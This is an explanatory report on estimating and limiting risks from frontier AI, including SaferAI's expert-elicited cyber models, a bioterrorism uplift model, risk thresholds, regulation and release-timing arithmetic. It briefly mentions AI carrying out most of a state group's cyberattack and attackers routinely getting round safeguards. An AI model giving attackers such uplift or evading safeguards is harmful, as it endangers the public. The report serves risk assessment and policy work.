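With the best AI systems of October 2025, expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was in email fraud by amateurs. The estimates generally rose again for a hypothetical system that could solve every problem in both benchmarks.

Murray and colleagues compare logarithms to see how much each quantity contributes to an increase. In the example with the 100 groups, the higher chance of success accounts for ln 1.5 / ln 2.376, or 47% of the increase. No single quantity was the largest driver in all nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest. They also found no clear sign that AI helps weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

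AI appeared to reduce the risk in the other two scenarios, which were espionage by the most capable states and ransomware (locking a victim's data and demanding payment) against large companies. This was partly because the estimators thought AI tools would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. The rest of the apparent reduction came from their ranges, since lowering the top of a range can reduce the mean even when the best guess rises. Suppose the baseline curve runs from 10 to 100 with a peak at 20, and an estimator who thinks AI helps attackers slightly gives a range of 15 to 30 with a peak at 22. The best guess has risen by 10%, but the mean has fallen from 31.7 to 22.2. An analyst should therefore check the best guesses too whenever the estimated risk falls unexpectedly.

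The espionage result also fits badly with later events. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It is hard to believe that AI mainly hindered the group, although this doesn't prove that AI made it more successful, and the group may not belong to the most capable tier.

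Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### Language models in place of experts

The nine human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate all the experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The ransomware scenario allows a comparison between the human and simulated estimates.

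| Estimate | Simulated experts compared with human ones |
|---|---|
| Chance of success at each step | Within 6% on average, never more than 15% apart |
| Numbers of attackers and attempts, damage | Often lower, by up to 70% |
| Increase in total risk | Much lower, in some cases by more than a factor of ten |
| Differences between experts | Smaller |

Two sets of estimates can therefore agree closely on most steps and still differ greatly in the total. If the simulated experts' estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were each 70% lower than the human experts', their total would be 0.3³, or 2.7%, of the human figure, even if the two groups agreed on every probability.

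Nobody knows whether the simulated experts or the humans are closer to the truth. The simulated experts sometimes gave lower estimates of added risk for a system that could solve a harder problem, even though their instructions specified that it could also solve all the easier ones. The humans made mistakes too. One gave the same answer at every level of difficulty, and another gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked the baseline.

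A developer that used only simulated experts might report an increase one-tenth as large as human experts would estimate. Since the two groups disagree mainly about quantities, a developer with little expert time should use that time to estimate quantities and use the language model to draft the probabilities.

### A bioterrorism model

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) applies similar arithmetic to individuals or very small groups trying to cause an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. Righetti, who works at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, supposes that a randomised trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. He also supposes that AI helps them write attack plans that a panel of experts judges satisfactory.

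The table shows his central inputs, with arrows where the scenario changes them. The last row also includes his 20% chance that an attack causes an epidemic.

| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would also succeed in real conditions | 67% | 26% | 26% |
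| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Contribution to the annual risk | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

For science graduates in the scenario, the calculation is 20 million × 11% × 26% × 0.06 per million × 20% = 0.69%. The risks from the three groups add up to 0.16% a year without AI help and 1.14% with it. Righetti's figures are 0.15% and about 1.0%, because he reports the median of a simulation instead of multiplying the central inputs.

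His central estimate for the size of an epidemic is 2.5 million deaths. The simulation gives 2,000 expected deaths a year at baseline and 14,000 in the scenario, an increase of 12,000. At $8.75 million per life, that is about $105 billion a year, which he rounds to $100 billion.

These "expected deaths" are also medians, so they are too low for comparing costs and benefits. Multiplying the central inputs gives about 4,000 and 28,000 deaths. The scenario's 90% range is 1,200 to 305,000 deaths, and if the results followed a log-normal distribution that wide, their mean would be about four times their median.

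### What drives the bioterrorism estimate

A reader might assume that the 10 percentage points explain the whole increase. Making the changes one at a time shows otherwise:

| Inputs | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.16% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises to 11% | 0.47% |
| Success also rises among PhDs and other people | 0.69% |
| Graduates and other people also become twice as willing to try | 1.14% |

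The trial in the scenario would measure only the change in graduates' success, which accounts for about a third of the increase. Another trial could measure the effect on PhDs, but no trial could show how many more people would decide to attack. Righetti assumes that knowing AI had improved their chances would lead some more people to attack. This assumption is plausible, but it adds more to the estimated risk than the measured result does.

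AI's help with attack planning seems to have no effect in the table, because success in real conditions stays at 67% and 26%. Righetti assumes that the extra people who reach this stage because of AI would be less able on average, and that AI's help with planning roughly makes up for their lower ability.

Raising two inputs together also increases the estimate by more than the sum of their separate effects. When he raises only the graduates' laboratory success to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. When he raises only their willingness, to one in a million, expected deaths stay below 33,000 a year. When he raises both, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

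The size of the epidemic matters as much as its probability. Most of the sources consulted imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths, but excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers this to 0.4 million to 1.1 million. In a further scenario, where AI also helps identify more dangerous viruses, the annual risk is only slightly higher, at 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000.

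Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median probability rose from 0.1% at baseline to 0.6% in the scenario, and their median estimate of deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. These estimates support the model's arithmetic more than its inputs, because the reviewers had read Righetti's estimates first. Some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same input didn't overlap. Among the specialists alone, the median probability tripled from 0.2% to 0.6%, but median deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000, so subtracting medians could mislead here too.

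The scenario does not describe the models of mid-2025, which made no detectable difference in the trial with 153 novices.

### What Bayesian networks add

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a probability that depends on the variables pointing to it. SaferAI uses a simple network to organise its multiplication. Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using Bayesian networks to set risk thresholds for cyberattacks, with phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to steal passwords or money, as their example.

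A network can also represent steps with a common cause. Suppose an attack has five steps and the average attacker has a 50% chance at each. Treating the steps as independent gives 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. But suppose half the attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average at each step is still 50%, but about 30% of attacks succeed, nearly ten times as many. A network can account for this with a variable for skill that points to all five steps.

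SaferAI avoids most of this error by asking for the chance of each step given that the attacker has completed the one before. This works if the experts assume the attacker has also completed all the earlier steps. But SaferAI doesn't link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although better odds would probably attract more. Righetti makes this link by hand when he raises willingness.

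The other advantage is that an analyst can update a network as evidence arrives. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that criminals can use AI to write convincing personal messages on a large scale. If they can, 12% of targets will fall for a message, and if they can't, 4% will, so she expects 6.4% of targets to fall for one. She then learns that companies are reporting a surge in such messages. She had put the chance of such reports at 60% if criminals have the ability and 20% if they don't. Her probability that they have it therefore rises from 30% to 56%, and the share of targets she expects to fall for a message rises to 8.5%. She can add benchmark scores, tests by human attackers and reports of real incidents to the network the same way.

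The more causes a variable has, the more probabilities experts must estimate. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. An analyst therefore has to leave out most of the possible arrows, and each omission is an assumption that one variable does not directly affect another.

### Whether splitting the question helps

Murray and colleagues argue that an expert can estimate a narrow step more easily than a whole attack, which requires her to keep many considerations in mind at once. Splitting the attack into steps also shows which step is hardest for the attacker, and so where a defence would do most good. But they acknowledge that a model includes only the routes someone wrote down, whereas an expert who estimates a whole attack can allow for routes she hasn't listed. Experts may also picture different methods for different steps,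 so their combined answers may describe an attack that nobody could carry out. Their compromise is to stop splitting where data already exist on the overall outcome.

None of this shows that splitting an estimate into parts makes the total more accurate. A fair test would take past events with known outcomes and ask one panel for the total and another for the parts. Righetti's reviewers also gave overall judgements, which were usually close to the totals their inputs implied, but they had just seen those totals.

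Whether it helps to split a risk estimate into inputs that are multiplied together depends largely on whether the errors cancel out. If each of six inputs is wrong by a factor of two, independently and in a random direction, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 5.5. If all six errors go the same way, it will be wrong by a factor of 64. A cautious expert who raises every input a little produces errors that all go the same way, without noticing.

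Experts can also disagree on narrow questions. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), found that cybersecurity experts differed widely about what Cybench results implied for risk, although on the whole they thought AI at the time gave attackers a slight advantage.

### What the total leaves out

SaferAI's networks leave out the chance that someone succeeds by a route outside the model. This omission matters most when the modelled risk is small, as in the safety arguments that Ord and colleagues examined. If two known routes have chances of 10% and 20%, an unknown route with a 5% chance raises the total from 28% to about 32%. If the known routes have chances of 0.1% and 0.2%, the same unknown route raises it from 0.3% to 5.3%.

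The models also leave out whole scenarios. The nine cyber models can't be added up into a figure for all cybercrime, and choosing scenarios that were common in the past tends to leave out new kinds of attack. Righetti's model excludes states and larger groups. Rare disasters are also hard to account for, because SaferAI asks experts about average damage, and few people can intuitively include a very small chance of an enormous loss in an average.

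These omissions make the totals too low, but others make them too high. SaferAI assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders don't improve their methods in response. It leaves out safeguards because people still regularly get round them. A developer that wants to know how much its safeguards reduce the risk should estimate the chance that an attacker defeats them. Because the total could be too low or too high, nobody should present it as either a minimum or a worst case.

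### From a benchmark to a real attack

The largest increase in SaferAI's results was in email fraud, which depends on deceiving people, but neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests that ability. The estimators had to guess how persuasive an AI system would be from how well it solved technical problems, so a developer can learn little from this result about what its benchmark score means.

The ranking of problems by difficulty is also imperfect. Cybench ranks them by how quickly the fastest human team solved each one, so a tedious problem can look hard. An AI model may solve a hard problem but fail easier ones, which leaves it with no obvious place on the scale.

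Trials that compare people with and without AI come closer to real use, as in Righetti's scenario. But they are slow and expensive, newer models soon replace the ones tested, and no one can run a realistic trial of a state's spies.

The best check on a risk model would be to compare its predictions with events. Murray and colleagues say that if a model predicts ten times as much cybercrime damage and consistent annual figures show no increase, its builders should review it. This could work for common crimes, but for attacks that cause epidemics it would take far too long. Fifty years without an attack would barely distinguish an annual risk of 0.15% from one of 1%, because the chance of seeing no attack in that time would be 93% in the first case and 61% in the second.

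### Disputes among risk modellers

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists questions that the field has not settled, based on a workshop of 22 experts. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act tells developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but there is no agreement on what that is. Nuclear engineers can specify most of the ways a reactor might fail before they calculate anything. General-purpose AI systems work in too many settings for that, so it is unclear how many scenarios a risk model should cover and in how much detail.

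The experts also left open whether to rely on one model or several, how to combine test results with expert judgement, and how to keep track of assumptions as AI changes. Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's scenarios with the Berkeley networks and treat the two as complementary. They also describe reporting risk in broad bands instead of exact probabilities. When experts' ranges cover a factor of a hundred or more, reporting a band may be more honest, although a decision-maker can't multiply it by the cost of a safeguard.

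How to validate a risk model seems the most urgent question, because the other choices are hard to judge until it is answered. If no one can tell which of two models is more accurate, a developer can choose the one that gives the lower total risk.

It therefore matters who builds the models and who checks them. Touzet and colleagues outline one arrangement in which developers do the modelling, independent experts audit it and regulators compare the results with a risk limit. The auditors would need to see the inputs, but publishing all of them could help an attacker. Righetti withholds some details that he may share with decision-makers on request. Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, in which some readers see more than others. They also call for institutions that can keep the models up to date, since a benchmark that separates strong systems from weak ones today may soon be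 too easy.

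## Deciding on release: risk limits and cost-benefit tests

A board that has a risk estimate still needs a rule for turning it into a decision. A risk limit forbids any release whose estimated risk exceeds a set level, whatever the benefit. A cost-benefit test puts a price on the expected harm and allows the release if the benefit is larger.

For the five-expert panel, the geometric mean of odds gave an annual risk of 0.22%, or 221 expected deaths a year, and the arithmetic mean gave 1.25%, or 1,252 deaths. Suppose the company's limit is 500 expected deaths a year and the release would bring society a net benefit of $5 billion a year, not counting harm from the epidemic. The board values a death at about $8.3 million, based on Righetti's rounded total.

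| Pooling rule | Expected deaths a year | Limit of 500 deaths | Cost of the deaths | Benefit of $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 221 | Met | $1.8 billion | Passes |
| Arithmetic mean | 1,252 | Broken | $10.4 billion | Fails |

The limit and the cost-benefit test give the same result here only because their thresholds are close, at annual risks of 0.5% and about 0.6%. If the benefit were $20 billion, the release would pass the cost-benefit test under either pooling rule, but the 1.25% estimate would still exceed the limit. If the benefit were only $1 billion, the release would fail the cost-benefit test under both rules, even though the 0.22% estimate is within the limit. A limit alone can therefore permit a risk that brings very little benefit, while a cost-benefit test can permit any number of deaths if the benefit is large enough.

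Since the decision depends on the pooling rule, the board should choose that rule before it sees the experts' answers. Otherwise, people who want to launch could push for the geometric mean because it gives a lower estimate. The arithmetic mean is the better default for expected deaths, so this board shouldn't release the model as it stands. It could still add safeguards and ask the experts again. The 1.25% estimate would have to fall by about 52% to pass the cost-benefit test and by about 60% to meet the risk limit.

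### Limits in other industries

Many regulators already use numerical limits. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, collected these examples:

| Activity | Limit |
|---|---|
| US aviation | 1 in a billion per flight-hour for failures that prevent safe flight and landing |
| British nuclear plants | For a member of the public's risk of death, "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million |
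| Transport of dangerous substances in Britain | For 1,000 deaths, unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year and acceptable at 1 in a million |
| Fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland | For 1,000 deaths, unacceptable at 1 in a billion a year and acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

What a risk limit means depends on its units as well as its number. A fleet that flew 10 million hours a year and only just met the aviation limit of one failure in a billion flight hours would have one such failure a century on average. A limit also needs to specify the area it covers. The US nuclear safety goals cover the risk to individuals within 1 mile of a plant and to the population within 50 miles. For a model that anyone can use over the internet, the area would probably have to be the whole world.

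Regulators often set one limit for the risk to each individual and another for accidents that kill many people at once. A common individual limit is one in a million a year, and the panel's model would meet it easily. Spread over about 8.2 billion people, 221 deaths a year give each person a risk of 1 in 37 million, and 1,252 deaths give 1 in 6.5 million. If everyone on Earth faced the permitted risk, about 8,200 people would die each year. Individual limits protect someone who lives beside a dangerous plant, but they do little to limit a small risk shared by everyone.

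For large accidents, analysts use an F/N curve, a graph of frequency (F) against number of deaths (N). The regulator draws a limit on the graph, and the activity has to stay below it for accidents of every size. The Dutch nuclear limit allows an accident with 10 deaths once in 100,000 years, one with 100 deaths once in 10 million years and one with 1,000 deaths once in a billion years. Each tenfold rise in deaths cuts the permitted frequency a hundredfold, because the regulator is more averse to one large disaster than to many small accidents with the same total deaths.

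The panel's model would fail badly by these standards. Even the lower estimate, a 0.22% annual chance of 100,000 deaths, is 22 times the frequency that the British transport limit treats as unacceptable for 1,000 deaths. The company could still be right to release the model, since it may bring far larger benefits than a lorry-load of chlorine. The limits are also better evidence of the risks regulators have accepted than of the risks they should accept. The British and Swiss limits for 1,000 deaths differ by a factor of 100,000. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and that few worked them out from costs and benefits.

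### As low as reasonably practicable

The British approach, which grew out of the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, combines risk limits with a cost-benefit test. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce, while one below the lower limit requires no further action from the operator. Between the two limits, the operator has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit.

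Suppose a safeguard would cost $20 million a year and save two lives a year, worth $16.6 million at the panel's value of $8.3 million per life. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it. Under ALARP, the company would probably have to buy it, because $20 million is not grossly more than $16.6 million, but could refuse if it cost $500 million. Critics say the rule is vague, encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation. Its advantage is that a company already under its limit, with 499 expected deaths against a maximum of 500, still has a reason to keep improving.

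The benefit in a cost-benefit test is hard to measure. Maritime regulators looked at aviation to work out how much benefit should accompany each death, and they measured benefit by the companies' revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, since a scientific discovery can be worth far more to the public than the developer earns from it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to decisions with high stakes and great uncertainty, and hard to apply to harms nobody can price. The panel's $5 billion benefit estimate could easily be as uncertain as its 1.25% risk estimate. If the company's staff supply both figures, someone else should check the benefit as carefully as the risk.

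### Using a limit to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues at GovAI don't think a risk limit, which they call a "risk threshold", should decide releases yet. They would use it mainly to set capability thresholds, because developers can test a model's abilities more reliably than they can estimate its risk. The developer would choose a limit, then build a risk model to find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed that limit and the safeguards that would bring the risk back down. US nuclear regulators use their safety goals similarly, to judge whether plants need new general requirements.

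Righetti's bioterrorism model illustrates these steps. Suppose the limit is an extra 0.2 percentage points of annual epidemic risk from science graduates. With his inputs, each additional percentage point of graduates who can make the virus adds about 0.031 points to that risk, so the developer would set its threshold at a trial result of about 6.4 percentage points. If AI also doubled graduates' willingness to attack, as he assumes in his scenario, the threshold would fall to about 2.7 points. The developer still has to guess how willing graduates would be to attack, but it makes that guess before it has a finished AI model that it wants to sell.

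A risk limit has other advantages over a threshold that a company chooses by intuition. It can put cyber and biological risks in the same units, which makes a developer less likely to tolerate ten times as much of one as of the other. It also accounts for how likely harm is, whereas a threshold based only on what a model could do may be too strict if the people who would misuse the model can't get access to it.

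The main argument against letting the limit determine release decisions is that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable. A strict limit would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. If the limit were 500 expected deaths, for example, a company with an estimate of 501 would have a reason to bring it down to 499. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check the estimates, or that companies could ask different assessors about different steps of an attack, which would make it harder for anyone to influence the overall estimate.

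Until estimates improve, they want limits to "inform" decisions without determining them. If the estimated risk exceeded the limit, for example, the company might have to run further tests or notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto. They would also let a company keep a capability threshold that seems too lax if the model's abilities bring substantial benefits or the company has good reasons to distrust the estimate. That freedom could make the limits much less effective, because a company can nearly always find a reason to distrust an estimate that would stop a launch. The company should at least have to write the reason down and defend it to someone who doesn't profit from the launch.

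### The case for letting limits decide

Capability thresholds leave out much of what determines risk. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these thresholds mostly measure whether harm is possible and often neglect outside factors, such as how many people want to attack. Two developers with equally capable models could create very different risks if one sells access to everybody and the other sells it only to laboratories it has vetted.

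In aviation, the regulator rather than the manufacturer sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Touzet and colleagues outline an arrangement that would bring AI closer to this, in which regulators compare developers' estimates with a limit. They reviewed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain events. Developers can't yet give comparable guarantees for AI, because they train their models instead of designing each part and don't fully understand how the models work. An AI regulator would therefore have to rely more on probability estimates than an aviation regulator does, with much worse data.

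Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to translate developers' thresholds for cyberattacks into expected harm. Starting from an estimate of $500 billion a year in cybercrime damage worldwide, they estimated how much a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add. They found that to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have if the model were open to the public, which implies that public access would add about $67 billion a year. Most of the inputs are the researchers' own assumptions. The $1 billion limit also comes from legal definitions of a single catastrophe, while their estimate covers a year of attacks of all sizes.

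Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons. Even for cyberattacks, the lowest threshold they propose does not depend on the dollar figures. A model crosses it by completing every step of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. They require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that a single lucky attempt doesn't decide the result. But with the type of interval they use, a single success is enough to meet that requirement. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. Using a capability threshold therefore also requires deciding how much testing is enough.

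Koessler and colleagues' caution about binding limits seems right for most releases, because credible estimates will often fall on both sides of the limit, as the five-expert panel's do. The case for a binding limit is strongest when all credible estimates fall on the same side.

### What frameworks and laws require

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. They could base the thresholds on capabilities, risk estimates or other factors. Jackson and colleagues find that the resulting thresholds are largely qualitative or based on capabilities, and that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" are too vague to enforce consistently. Developers publish these thresholds in documents called *frontier safety frameworks*, which rarely state the acceptable level of risk explicitly. *Evaluating AI Providers'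 Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one framework a score of 8% for defining its risk tolerance, because readers have to infer the tolerance from the capability thresholds. It recommends that the company state the most risk it will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity.

The thresholds are also hard to compare. According to Anterola and colleagues, Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" but gives no figure. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what the model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic put off setting a cyber threshold, then dropped the category in February 2026. Some frameworks also include benefits. Ziosi and colleagues report that Meta pairs its risk assessments with benefit assessments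 and that Anthropic weighs risks against benefits when it defines its deployment standards.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. Developers of the most advanced models can choose to follow it as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. A company that signs the code must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but it may do so in words, such as "unlikely" and "high". It must also define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities and justify why using them keeps the risk acceptable. It may add risk estimates to these tiers. The company may develop a model, use it internally or sell it only if it judges both the individual risks and the model's overall risk to be acceptable.

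The code also requires a safety margin for errors in the assessment, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. If a company has a limit of 0.5% and thinks its estimates could be three times too low, it should release only if the estimate is below about 0.17%. The panel's model would fail that test under either pooling rule. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often omit such margins.

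Under the code, each company chooses how much risk it will accept. CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Lohn's paper, notes that the company must at least define its criteria in advance, so it can't relax them as a launch approaches. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Martino Lena (2026) objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that the office is enforcing definitions that the developers partly wrote. She proposes a public classification of the choices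 behind a safety claim, such as when to stop testing.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, define a catastrophe as killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, but they don't limit its probability. Anterola and colleagues point out that SB 53 penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own framework. A company with a lax framework could therefore comply more easily than one with a strict framework.

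| | Explicit test of acceptable risk | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Yes, each company sets its own | None required |
| EU code of practice | Yes, each company sets and justifies its own | None required for the probability or severity of harm |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No common test | Size of a catastrophe, but not its acceptable probability |

None of them requires a company to state the highest probability of catastrophe it will accept.

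### Limits for people who never agreed to them

Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set risk limits, since most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Regulators can also consult the public and protect people who would otherwise bear an unfair share of the risk. US rules for oil and gas facilities, for example, set stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

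Some regulators have set risk limits by comparison with the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving. This reasoning is weak when applied to AI. Drivers benefit from the journey and can choose to drive less, but people who have never used a chatbot can't opt out of an epidemic that one helped cause. A cost-benefit test makes the problem worse, because it lets gains to customers in one country outweigh deaths in another. A national regulator also has no mandate from the foreigners who would die, so a limit for worldwide risks should ideally come from an international agreement.

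But requiring everyone's consent would not work, because a single person could block any release. Blocking a release would also impose a delay on people who didn't consent to it, including some who might have lived longer because of a medical discovery. Companies already make these decisions for everyone whenever they release a model, usually without stating how much risk they accept. It would be better for an elected government to set a limit in public, even an imperfect one, because people could at least object to it and vote for someone who would change it.

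### Releases that pass one at a time

A limit on each release doesn't limit the total risk. If every new model adds 221 expected deaths a year and stays in use, each one meets the limit of 500, but three together add 663 and ten add 2,210. A company could also split one risky release into several smaller ones that each pass.

The US rules for rocket launches offer a partial solution. They used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016 the regulator replaced these with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000, about the same as the three old limits added together. An AI company could likewise set one annual limit for all its models and all kinds of harm. If the limit were 500 deaths and its existing models already accounted for 400, a new model could add only 100 unless the company made the old ones safer.

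Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks usually judge each risk separately and either omit the total risk or leave it implicit. There is no obvious way to add deaths from an epidemic to lost privacy, or to decide whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a model that is otherwise very safe. But when the harms are all deaths, a company has no good reason not to add them.

A company's total risk still leaves out the risk from its competitors. A regulator could set a limit for the whole industry and give each developer a share, but the first companies might use up the allowance before safer rivals could enter. The EU code's "overall systemic risk" covers one model at a time, so it doesn't add up risk across companies either.

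### When every developer has the same excuse

A company can use marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, to argue for releasing the model even when total risk is already too high. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies marginal risk to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It counts a model's added risk as minimal if the model only does what cheap and accessible tools can already do. It recommends light checks for models well below the frontier and the most intensive checks for models that exceed the best closed models. This is a sensible way to allocate scarce testers, but not to decide whether the total risk is acceptable.

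*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could make total risk grow exponentially. Ziosi and colleagues compare this kind of gradual increase to a frog that doesn't notice the water heating up. Suppose the annual risk is 0.2% and each new model raises it by a tenth of its current level. A rule that allows any release to add up to 0.15 percentage points would allow all of the next 20 models, because even the twentieth adds only 0.12 points. By then the annual risk would be about 1.3%.

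Companies can also use this excuse before anyone has released a model. Koessler and colleagues point out that if each company counts its competitors' expected models as part of the baseline, each may act recklessly because it expects the others to. The companies' predictions then come true, even though none of them would have released first.

European transport regulation uses a relative standard that requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones, so the permitted risk can't rise from one generation to the next. But a new AI model usually adds to the models already in use, whereas a new railway often replaces an old one. To account for this, a regulator could set the baseline as the risk on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2026, and count all the risk that developers have added since then.

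The baseline also affects what the EU code requires. The code's security commitment, which is meant partly to prevent theft, doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. The exemption makes sense for each company, because a thief would gain little by stealing a weaker model. But a single developer can exempt every company's weaker models by publishing a powerful one.

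## Deciding how long to delay and how much to spend

A company whose model fails a risk limit or a cost-benefit test can wait while researchers make the model safer, or pay for more of that research, instead of abandoning the model. In either case, it needs to know whether the reduction in risk justifies the delay or expense.

### A break-even rule for delay

Suppose a release would bring a benefit of B a year, and a catastrophe would cost L. If the company releases now, the chance of a catastrophe is p₀. If it first spends t years on safety work, the chance is p₁. Waiting gives up t × B in benefits and avoids an expected loss of (p₀ − p₁) × L, so it pays if

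(p₀ − p₁) × L > t × B.

If the harm from a catastrophe would equal 100 years of benefit, each year of delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. A two-week delay, about as long as one of OpenAI's training pauses in 2026, would have to cut it by about 0.04 points.

Ben is the adviser who thought six more months of testing would cut the risk from 1% to 0.6%, a fall of 0.4 percentage points. A six-month delay is justified only if the risk falls by more than 0.5 points, so on these figures the company should release now. It should wait if it thinks a catastrophe would be worse than losing 125 years of benefit.

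Applying the rule requires an estimate of how much the risk would fall, and survey organisers seldom ask experts for one. None of the surveys described earlier included a question about how much lower the risk would be if a particular release came a year later.

Delay is often worthwhile only for a limited time. Suppose the risk starts at 10% and each year of work removes a fifth of the remaining risk. The risk then falls by 2.0, 1.6, 1.28, 1.02 and 0.82 percentage points in successive years, so the company should wait four years and release at a risk of about 4.1%. If the work removed only a twentieth of the remaining risk each year, the risk would fall by 0.5 points in the first year, and the company shouldn't wait at all.

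The rule only compares releasing now with releasing later, so it can favor releasing now when safety progress is slow, even if the model is too risky to release at all. A 10% chance of losing 100 years of benefit is an expected loss of ten years, so releasing at that risk makes sense only if the model will stay useful for more than ten years. If it will be obsolete in three, the company should withhold it.

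### What a test is worth

A company can also delay to find out how dangerous the model is. Suppose releasing a model would bring $20 billion in benefits, but there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous and would cause $1,000 billion of harm. Releasing it untested has an expected value of $20 billion − 0.05 × $1,000 billion = −$30 billion, so without a test the best choice is not to release it, which has a value of $0.

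With a perfect test, the company releases in the 95% of cases where the model is safe and gains 0.95 × 20 = $19 billion on average. That is the value of the test. Now suppose the test misses one dangerous model in ten but never fails a safe one. The model passes in 95.5% of cases, including 0.5% in which it is dangerous, so the test is worth

0.955 × 20 − 0.005 × 1,000 = $14.1 billion.

A test that misses more than about 39% of dangerous models is worth nothing here, because the company still shouldn't release a model that passes. A test is also worth little if the company is already nearly sure whether the model is dangerous. If the chance of danger were 0.1%, the company would release the model anyway, and even a perfect test would add only about $1 billion. In this example, a perfect test is most valuable when the chance of danger is 2%, where the company would otherwise be undecided.

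A test is worth less the longer it takes. Suppose the model will be obsolete in two years and earns its $20 billion evenly until then. A six-month test leaves $15 billion to earn, so the imperfect test is worth 0.955 × 15 − 5 = $9.3 billion. An 18-month test leaves $5 billion, which is slightly less than the expected harm from a model that has passed, so the company might as well not run it. If the chance of danger were 1%, even a one-year test would take too long, because releasing untested would be worth $10 billion and waiting for the result would be worth $8.9 billion.

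### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. He asks when people alive today should want it launched if they cared only about the length and quality of their own lives. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that after a successful launch, new medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

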